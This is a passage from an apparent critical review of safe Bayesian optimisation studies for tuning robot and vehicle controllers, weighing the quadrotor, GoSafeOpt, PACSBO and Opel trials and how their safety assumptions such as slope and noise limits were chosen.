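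None of these studies provides that evidence. The quadrotor study relied on intuition about how quickly performance would change. GoSafeOpt used a good simulator but still needed experiments on the arm to finish choosing its settings. PACSBO estimates one of the unknown quantities, but only on a laboratory pendulum and with other assumptions fixed in advance.

The Opel study comes closest, because it took place outside the laboratory and its safety test did not depend on $\beta$ or the kernel. Stenger and colleagues cite it as evidence that Bayesian optimisation can reduce the time and expertise needed to adapt controllers to new vehicles. But the engineers still had to supply slope limits, and the study did not show that another team with another car would choose valid ones.

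The survey also recommends distinguishing more clearly between kinds of safety, such as deterministic guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and cautious exploration. In the hardware trials, the Opel's guarantee was deterministic but depended on slope and noise limits that nobody had verified on the car. The quadrotor's fixed $\beta$ gave cautious exploration, but no theorem gave a failure probability for the run. Neither trial recorded a safety violation, but that alone does not show which approach would be safer on a different machine.
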